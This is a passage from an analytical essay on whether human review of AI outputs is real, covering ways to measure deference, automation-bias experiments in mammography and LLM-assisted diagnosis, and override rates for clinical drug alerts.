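Calculating c, f or either of Schemmer's rates requires knowing the right answers. Schemmer and colleagues knew which hotel reviews were fake because those came from people paid to write them. An employer can estimate c and f by planting deliberately wrong cases, called seeded errors, or by re-examining a sample of both confirmed and overridden files. Both methods require someone to decide which tier is right.

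This may be impossible to settle for some AI Act tiers, as with the software that flags CVs without a required licence. An employer could ask a panel of lawyers for an answer key, but c would then measure how often the reviewer agrees with the panel. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, has the same limitation. It counts an output as correct if it agrees with labels people assigned, and warns that some labels may be wrong.

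Even a few wrong labels in the key distort the results when the classifier is accurate. Suppose the panel is wrong about 30 of the bank's 1,000 systems, all of which the classifier got right. The key now shows 40 classifier errors instead of 10. The bank's reviewer still catches 8 of the 10 real errors and correctly confirms almost all of the other 30 classifications. Her measured catch rate falls from 80 to about 20 per cent, the same as the officer's. Leaving out every disputed system would avoid this, but only the easy ones would remain in the test.

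*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging reliance by its outcomes when there is no clear right answer. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). But outcomes would be a poor guide to risk tiers. They may take years to appear, and an authority is probably less likely to examine a system that its owner filed as minimal-risk, so the worst errors could be found last.

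Researchers can test for deference without knowing the correct tier. They could give two groups of reviewers the same file, but suggest the tier "minimal" to one group and "high" to the other. Both suggestions can't be right, so if 95 per cent of the first group confirm "minimal" and 93 per cent of the second confirm "high", at least 93 per cent of one group approved a wrong tier, even if no lawyer can say which group. That result would come close to the definition of a rubber stamp, though it would not show how accurate the reviewers were.

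### Time per case and written reasons

An employer without an answer key may look at how long each review took. Someone who confirms a two-page description after three seconds has not read it. Except in such extreme cases, time is a weak sign of whether a review was real. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases that creditors stood to win because the debtor had not responded. With an AI assistant, they made fewer errors and took 24 to 34 per cent less time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking AI agents' work. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

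More time doesn't guarantee a better review either. In the bean-counting task, Bo and colleagues gave some participants advice without the final figure, so they had to calculate it themselves. These participants spent much longer on the advice and resisted harmful advice more often, but also made less use of helpful advice.

A quick review may be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a task where a full check takes nine lookups of three minutes each and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check saves time on average only if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. When an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did this task, 96 per cent of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine. This isn't direct evidence about people, but if the officer worked the same way, an average of 13 minutes per file could mean that she checked about half of the files thoroughly and the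 rest not at all.

Written reasons may be more useful, but they are easy to produce without thinking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research finding that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. An officer who already thinks "limited" is right might paste in the classifier's explanation without noticing that it refers to the wrong article. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining correction rates, review times and the reasons for rejecting outputs, and reading individual cases closely, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. However, reasons for rejection cover only the overrides, and most of the harm from rubber-stamping comes from the outputs that officers confirm.

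Someone reading the officer's reasons could look for facts that the classifier did not have. The officer could have copied "chatbot, interacts with the public" from the screen, but to write "the recruitment team now uses it for interviews", she must have learned about the system from another source.

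## What clinicians do when the software's suggestion is wrong

Radiology researchers can test whether a reviewer catches a deliberately wrong suggestion, because biopsies and later scans usually show what the right answer was. Radiologists also sort mammograms into risk tiers, using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain and usually leads to another scan within months, and 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. A radiologist who confirms or changes a suggested BI-RADS category is doing much the same job as the compliance officer.

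### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested categories. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Correct across the 40 |
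|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column weights the two published rates by the test's mix of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have scored 70 per cent. Only the very experienced radiologists beat that, by about one percentage point. The other two groups did worse because they caught few of the wrong suggestions and changed about a fifth of the right ones.

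The inexperienced radiologists may fit the definition of a rubber stamp. They kept a right category 79.7 per cent of the time and failed to correct a wrong one 80.2 per cent of the time. Some of those failures could have been changes to another wrong category, but if most were acceptances, these radiologists approved wrong categories about as readily as right ones. They would still have disagreed with the tool in about one case in five, so their agreement rate would not have seemed worrying. The very experienced radiologists were not rubber stamps, since they accepted at most 54.5 per cent of the wrong categories.

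Suggestions that were too high especially swayed inexperienced clinicians. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias in that direction, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced clinicians and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, such errors would mean unnecessary biopsies.

Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, which makes the figures hard to interpret. The radiologists probably would have made some of their mistakes even without the wrong suggestions, and correct suggestions probably prevented others. The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent is therefore the difference between good and bad advice. If good advice helped at all, that difference is larger than the harm from bad advice alone.

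*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the tool was simulated, that real tools err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez seems right to conclude that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening. The simulation is probably the least serious of the three problems, because the radiologists thought the tool was real, and later experiments with a commercial product also found large effects.

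### Which clinicians resist

Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, but the most experienced still missed more than half of the wrong categories. A newer experiment had more encouraging results. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Half were in their first three years, and the rest were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

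Each resident read 15 invented cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. The researchers made two versions of every case, one with an estimate that fitted the findings and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and no resident saw both versions of a case. The table shows how often the residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

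| Residents | Cases | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | All | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage | Malignant | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced | All | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced | Malignant | 88.0% | 96.0% |

A falsely low risk estimate led the early-stage residents to mishandle about half of the cancers. The advanced residents hardly reacted to wrong estimates at all. (The rise from 88 to 96 per cent amounts to two more correct answers out of 25, which could easily be chance.)

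Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse than the residents, so we can't conclude that a few years of training cures automation bias. The residents had an easier job. They read written reports that already spelled out the findings, so anyone who knew the rules could work out the category without interpreting an image. Half of the AI's estimates were wrong, often badly, which an alert resident might notice. The researchers also asked the residents to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate on every case. Unlike a confirm button, that question encourages people to consider whether the estimate is wrong.

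Even with a correct estimate, the early-stage residents put only 57.3 per cent of cases, and only 44 per cent of malignant ones, in the right BI-RADS group. People who can't reliably work out the group have little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, a comparison missing from the two breast-imaging experiments. On scans where the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could shift a group's result, but the direction agrees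 with the breast-imaging experiments.

### Cancers that the software missed

The software can also be wrong by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen cases on which the product often failed. It missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women.

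Of the cancers that the software missed, readers detected a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The readers were experienced and used a real product. This is the clearest evidence so far of errors of omission in medicine, though it comes from only ten readers.

The false alarms had the opposite effect from what Dratsch and colleagues would lead us to expect. The readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21 to 39 per cent when the software wrongly flagged something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full journal article, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. With the software on, two did, although it displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A reader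 could reasonably take such low scores as reassurance that the mammogram was normal.

The order of the rounds allows another explanation. All ten readers worked without AI first. If they had become less willing to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which matches the results. The software may well have caused that shift by making readers feel that something else was also checking for cancer. But the researchers could have ruled out an order effect by having half of the readers start with AI.

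Eye-tracking modestly supports the idea that readers searched less with AI. When the software had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. That difference is small compared with the fall in detection, so readers may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because nothing was marked there.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, which is closer to what a compliance officer gets from a modern classifier. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.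 For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases where both groups had the same good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice made the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the altered cases, which is much better than Dratsch's radiologists did.

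Their two advantages were that they could use other medical resources and could leave the advice unread. According to the digest NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the apparent resistance came from people who never saw the errors. Sánchez points out that every participant had received the training, so the trial also doesn't show whether it worked. No group worked without recommendations, so the harm from bad advice again can't be separated from the help from good advice.

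In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A diagnostic assistant monitored every conversation and generated suggestions, which the doctor could see in 140 consultations and only the researchers could see in the other 120. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

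The researchers knew what the assistant would have suggested, so they could count how often doctors made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The table gives the raw counts for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis. The third row is calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: doctor right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
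| Assistant wrong: doctor made the same mistake | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor right | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| All consultations: doctor right | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

When the software's suggestion was wrong but hidden from the doctors, they still made the same wrong diagnosis 40 per cent of the time, because these were hard cases with symptoms that misled both doctor and software. When the wrong suggestion was visible, the figure was 57 per cent. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all of those matches would have been counted as following bad advice, though perhaps only 17 points came from the display. Even that difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

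Seeing a suggestion moved the doctors towards it by about 18 points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong. The people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues were similarly poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The doctors' diagnoses still improved overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The adjusted rate on the trial's main measure, whether any of up to three diagnoses was right, rose from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent.

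Yet the doctors did little to improve on the assistant's suggestions. Its leading suggestions were right in 89 of the 140 consultations where it displayed them (64 per cent). The doctors' first choice was right in 56 per cent. They changed 16 of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6 of its wrong ones. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant, because it could rate more than one diagnosis as highly likely. The researchers found no significant difference between physicians and software on the three-diagnosis measure.

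The benefit seemed to depend on difficulty. Doctors did 43.9 points better with the assistant in the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points worse in the easiest quarter. But the researchers defined a case as hard if the unassisted doctors did badly on it. Some of those doctors will have been unlucky, and any comparison group would then have looked better, so 43.9 points is probably an overestimate. Good luck among the unassisted doctors could likewise account for much of the loss on easy cases.

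### Advice that was right

In all these experiments, a reviewer who resisted every suggestion would have done well on the wrong ones, but would have been useless in practice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied what physicians do with mostly good advice. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and answered four questions about what to do. After each answer, they saw or requested advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. Average scores rose from 47 to 65 per cent among physicians whose patient was a white man, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those whose patient was a Black woman.

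Most physicians initially got the first question wrong. Only 12 per cent chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department, while 62 per cent wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days. Much of the improvement came from physicians who changed their answer to this question after reading GPT-4's recommendation.

These physicians overcame their first impressions, but Goh and colleagues did not plant errors, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they recognised good advice or would have followed any advice. Worryingly, when the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. It would then have confirmed the mistake of a physician who had already chosen that test, and answering first would not have protected them.

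Other physicians left good advice unused. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76 per cent with access, 74 per cent without it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first idea, but the trial did not test either explanation. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Deference is therefore only half of the problem. The next section covers the other half, when clinicians dismiss what the software tells them.

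The best evidence on benefits comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. If radiologists had been missing many cancers because the AI failed to flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of cancers found between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

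MASAI is strong evidence against the claim that automation bias makes AI support harmful, but much weaker evidence that the human review is real. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and software, and a sufficiently good tool could produce these results even if reviewers caught few of its errors. The experiments with planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but under artificial conditions, and no study seems to have measured both at once.

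### Anchoring

An anchor is a first answer that pulls later judgements towards it. A radiologist who sees "category 4" before studying the image may look for features that would justify a 4, and will usually find some. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of research at the university, reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The researchers had expected this effect to be weaker in experienced clinicians, but physicians showed it too. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first.

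Clinicians can also anchor on their own first idea, which would explain why physicians using GPT-4 scored barely better than those without it. The first idea has an advantage whether it comes from the clinician or the tool, and the confirm button always puts the tool's suggestion first.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. "Automation bias" may therefore be partly an ordinary habit of taking advice when uncertain, and an employer wouldn't remove that habit by replacing the classifier with a colleague who suggests the tier.

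### The cost of checking

Earlier research on automation bias found that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education. This helps to explain why the screening readers resisted false alarms but missed unflagged cancers. A reader can check a mark by looking at one spot, but to check for unmarked cancers she has to search the whole image as she would without the software, which then saves her no effort.

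Software also changes where clinicians look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the 12 radiologists read images from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI support. Concentrating on the flagged areas helps when the flags are in the right places, but it would make it easier to miss a cancer that the software did not flag.

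A mark is easy to check only for someone who knows what to look for. In the aneurysm experiment, some false marks pointed at harmless anatomical variations, such as an artery that briefly splits in two. An inexperienced reader could look straight at one and not know it was harmless. Very experienced readers could check a mark at a glance, but the others found it nearly impossible, which would explain the gap between 19 and 7 readings out of 30.

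Sánchez suggests that the same distinction explains why AI support helps with mammograms but not with open-ended diagnosis. Radiologists can inspect a flagged region in seconds, but a physician who wants to verify a full diagnosis has to reason through the case again. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and the copilot trial is some evidence against it, since those doctors did improve on hard, open-ended cases. However, they could check a suggestion fairly easily by asking the patient more questions. Their consultations took 10.7 per cent longer.

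### Learned trust

Dratsch and colleagues first gave the radiologists ten correct suggestions so that they would find the tool credible, and people come to trust real tools in the same way. Much of this trust is reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a reviewer working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the tool is right 95 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. Their answers will differ in 32 cases out of 100, and the tool will be right in 28.5 of those. A reviewer who knows only that she disagrees with the tool should defer to it, because the odds are about eight to one that it is right.

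If she always defers, she catches none of the tool's errors, even though deferring is a good bet each time. To catch any, she needs some sign in the particular case that the tool is less reliable than usual. The advanced residents seem to have been able to spot such signs. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when its estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

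Clinicians can also keep trusting software after its performance declines, or trust it without ever having had good reason to. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers then tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians had not noticed, because they see patients one at a time and can't observe an error rate. They need feedback to learn how much to trust software, and that feedback was poor even in a field where the patients it misses become visibly ill.

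### Rare errors

People are bad at finding things that are rare. Only about 0.4 per cent of women screened have cancer, and the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that false negatives rise as the share of real cases falls. After hundreds of normal images, a reader expects the next one to be normal and needs more evidence to call it abnormal.

Wolfe was talking about disease, but the same thing plausibly happens with a tool's mistakes. A reviewer who meets a wrong tier once in a hundred files has little reason to expect one in the next. Rarer errors do less total harm, but each one may be more likely to get past the reviewer, because she has had fewer warnings that the tool can fail. This complicates the common objection that experiments exaggerate automation bias by using so many errors. Experimenters use high error rates for a practical reason. At a rate of 1 per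 cent, each of Dratsch's radiologists would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet 12 wrong suggestions.

Review becomes harder to justify as a tool improves, even if the reviewer keeps catching the same share of errors, and harder still if that share falls. Suppose a tool gets 10 of 1,000 tiers wrong, and a reviewer wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of the tiers it gets right. If she catches half of the tool's errors, she removes 5 and adds about 5. If she catches only 20 per cent because errors are rare, she removes 2 and adds about 5, which leaves about 13 wrong tiers instead of 10.

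## Why clinicians dismiss most alerts, and what override rates show

The clinicians in those experiments often followed software that suggested a wrong answer, but clinicians usually dismiss software warnings about prescriptions. Hospital systems log these dismissals automatically, so researchers have far more data on overrides than on deference. An override rate is still about as hard to interpret as the compliance officer's agreement rate, because the log doesn't show which warnings deserved attention.

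### From the order to the override

Suppose a hospital doctor orders haloperidol, an antipsychotic, for an agitated patient who already takes another drug that lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover electrically. If this interval gets too long, the heart can fall into a dangerous rhythm. The software compares the order with the patient's medication list and a database of known interactions, finds a match, and displays a warning when the doctor tries to sign. The doctor then has to cancel the order or override the warning.

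A flow chart in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), a thesis from Rotterdam, shows the ways a doctor can respond to an alert. The doctor may dismiss it unread, read it but misunderstand it, understand it but decide that the patient needs the drug anyway, or mean to cancel the order but press the wrong button. The log records all four as overrides, but only the third is a deliberate decision about the patient. If a false alarm makes the doctor cancel a suitable order, the log records an accepted alert, even though the cancellation is a medication error.

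Deliberate overrides are often sensible. The doctor may have seen a recent heart tracing and plan to take another. Sometimes the warning is mistaken. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the software warned against combining two blood thinners when doctors were replacing one with the other, because it still counted the old drug as active.

### Where "49 to 96 per cent" comes from

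Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. The range comes from a 2006 literature review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg.

The review found only nine publications with override figures, and both ends of the range come from Boston. The low end, 49 per cent, was the override rate for one type of allergy alert at a teaching hospital, where it rose to 73 per cent over five years. The high end, 96 per cent, was the rate for medium-severity interaction alerts in primary care. The range leaves out some lower figures from the same review, such as 27 per cent for serious overdose warnings. It therefore gives little indication of the normal override rate for a whole hospital.

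Several recent override rates are near or above the top of the range. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98 per cent override rate for 850,672 medication alerts in the same year. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 interaction alerts.

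Some studies found lower override rates. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in England override 69 per cent of 199 alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that primary care clinicians in Harvard-affiliated practices overrode 60 per cent of interaction alerts, after many unimportant alerts had already been removed.

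### The arithmetic of false alarms

A high override rate may simply mean that most of the alerts are false. Suppose that 2 per cent of drug orders are dangerous. The software has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which means that it flags 90 per cent of the dangerous orders, and a specificity of 80 per cent, which means that it leaves 80 per cent of the safe orders alone. Out of 10,000 orders, 200 are dangerous and the software flags 180 of them. It also flags 20 per cent of the 9,800 safe orders, which is 1,960. The share of alerts that are true is

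180 ÷ (180 + 1,960) = 8.4%

For software that flags nine in ten dangerous orders, about eleven in twelve alerts are therefore false alarms. A prescriber who judged every alert perfectly would override 91.6 per cent of them. The table shows how these figures change if specificity improves and everything else stays the same.

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Override rate of a perfect prescriber |
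|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 1,960 | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| 95% | 180 | 490 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 99% | 180 | 98 | 64.7% | 35.3% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the software flagged all 200 dangerous orders at the original specificity, only 9.3 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

These inputs are invented but plausible. Van der Sijs cites a test of pharmacy software on serious drug interactions in which sensitivity ranged from 44 to 88 per cent and specificity from 71 to 100 per cent. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found that 28 (7.3 per cent) were clinically relevant. The study selected drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

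The calculation also shows why a target for the override rate can backfire. Van der Sijs mentions that other researchers proposed a cap of 40 per cent but gave no reason for it. In the example, careful prescribers could meet that cap only if the software's specificity were about 98.8 per cent. With worse software, they would have to cancel safe orders to meet it.

Some override rates are too high to be justified by false alarms alone. Prescribers in Alabama accepted only 1.1 per cent of alerts. If 8.4 per cent of those alerts were true, prescribers must have dismissed at least 87 per cent of the true ones. The actual share of true alerts in Alabama can't be determined from the log, so we don't know whether this happened.

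### More alerts and repeated alerts

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, where clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. The other is desensitization, where they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. If desensitization were the main cause, clinicians should respond to a new alert most often in its first months and less often after that.

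The records covered 326,203 drug alerts and about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder, so someone who would have accepted 20 per cent would accept 14 per cent. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Clinicians with more patients or visits did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

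Ancker and colleagues interpret this as support for overload, but dismissing reminders could also partly explain why some clinicians receive more of them. A reminder about an overdue vaccination is likely to return until somebody acts on it, so clinicians who dismiss reminders will tend to accumulate more of them, and more repeats. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload theory. Desensitization also remains possible. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

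Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 per cent of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2 per cent. These rates were so low that no factor could have reduced them much further.

### How many overrides were right

Judging whether an override was reasonable requires checking the patient's record. Nanji, Seger and colleagues did this for a sample of overrides from one teaching hospital. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that clinicians there overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports the results of an earlier study of outpatient clinicians in the Boston area. The table also includes the Harvard-affiliated practices and the Boston intensive care units.

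| Setting | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital (Nanji and colleagues) | 73.3% | about 60% |
| Boston-area outpatient care | 52% | 53% |
| Harvard-affiliated primary care | 60% | 68.2% |
| Boston intensive care units | 88.5% | 81.6% |

The intensive care units had the highest override rate and the highest share of appropriate overrides. Four settings are too few to establish a pattern, and the reviewers used different criteria and samples. The Harvard figure comes from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts, so it may understate the share of appropriate overrides among their colleagues. Still, these figures are no reason to assume that a hospital with a higher override rate has a larger share of inappropriate overrides.

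Nanji's figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of useful alerts that clinicians acted on. By those figures, clinicians overrode 73.3 per cent of alerts, and 40 per cent of those overrides were wrong, so they wrongly dismissed about 29 of every 100 alerts and accepted about 27. If all 27 were useful, clinicians acted on about 48 per cent of the useful alerts. The true share is lower if some of the 27 were false alarms.

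The average combines types of alert with very different rates. In Nanji's hospital, 98 per cent of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, as were 96.5 per cent of overrides of allergy alerts. The figure was 26.4 per cent for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2.2 per cent for those that did so because of poor kidney function.

Kidney alerts are not valuable everywhere. In the Boston intensive care units, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital's previous, home-built software had not issued them. The override rate for kidney alerts therefore depends on which warnings a hospital classifies as kidney alerts.

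Inappropriate overrides seem to lead to more harm to patients. In the intensive care study, reviewers found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Most were only possible injuries, and many were QT intervals that had become too long. The reviewers also considered the patient's original QT interval when judging whether an override was appropriate. If a patient's interval was already long, the override was more likely to be judged inappropriate and the patient was more likely to cross the threshold for injury, so the comparison probably overstates how much harm the overrides caused.

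### Overriding and fatigue

Many papers treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, define alert fatigue partly by elevated override rates. Fatigue defined this way can't explain why override rates are high.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, object that fatigue is a subjective state that overrides and response times measure poorly. They interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts, and others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further. Many in the second group did not feel fatigued, because they thought they could tell quickly which alerts mattered. Other doctors found alerts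 tiring because they did work through them, so they could have low override rates and still be exhausted.

Some of the doctors also found alerts useful even though they had quickly overridden them, because the alerts had made them stop and think. The doctor with the haloperidol order might read the warning, keep the order and arrange a heart tracing. The log would show an override even though the warning had changed what the doctor did.

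The interviews also have a weakness, since a doctor who dismisses alerts at a glance may never learn which ones were important. They show that the usual measure is unreliable, but doctors' feelings of fatigue would be an equally poor guide to what they miss. A better measure will take time to develop. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the related problem with bedside monitors, found that many publications did not properly define it. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, want hospitals to measure the burdens of software alerts, monitor alarms and mental effort separately.

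Researchers can learn more about clinicians' attention by comparing override rates for alerts of differing importance, because a clinician who reads alerts should dismiss the weaker ones more often. For example, a warning is usually less informative if the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds of accepting an interaction alert were only 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. At that ratio, clinicians who accepted 20 per cent of alerts about drugs new to the patient would accept fewer than 1 per cent of alerts about drugs the patient had taken before.

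Prescribers' responses showed a similar contrast for a rare alert, based on patients' genes, which warned that a patient might break down certain anti-inflammatory drugs slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that prescribers accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases, or 63 per cent. Its totals imply that they accepted 96 per cent of alerts when the patient had no earlier record of such a drug and 40 per cent when there was one. Acceptance was 60 per cent in both 2020 and 2024, so prescribers had not grown tired of this alert.

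In Alabama, by contrast, the patient's history made almost no difference. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of allergy alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8 per cent when there was no record of this. They overrode 98.5 per cent even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. This looks much more like habit, an explanation Masud and colleagues also suggest. However, nine in ten of these alerts were for a drug only related to the one on the patient's allergy list, so most of the alerts in every group may have been false.

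### Cutting, tiering and repairing alerts

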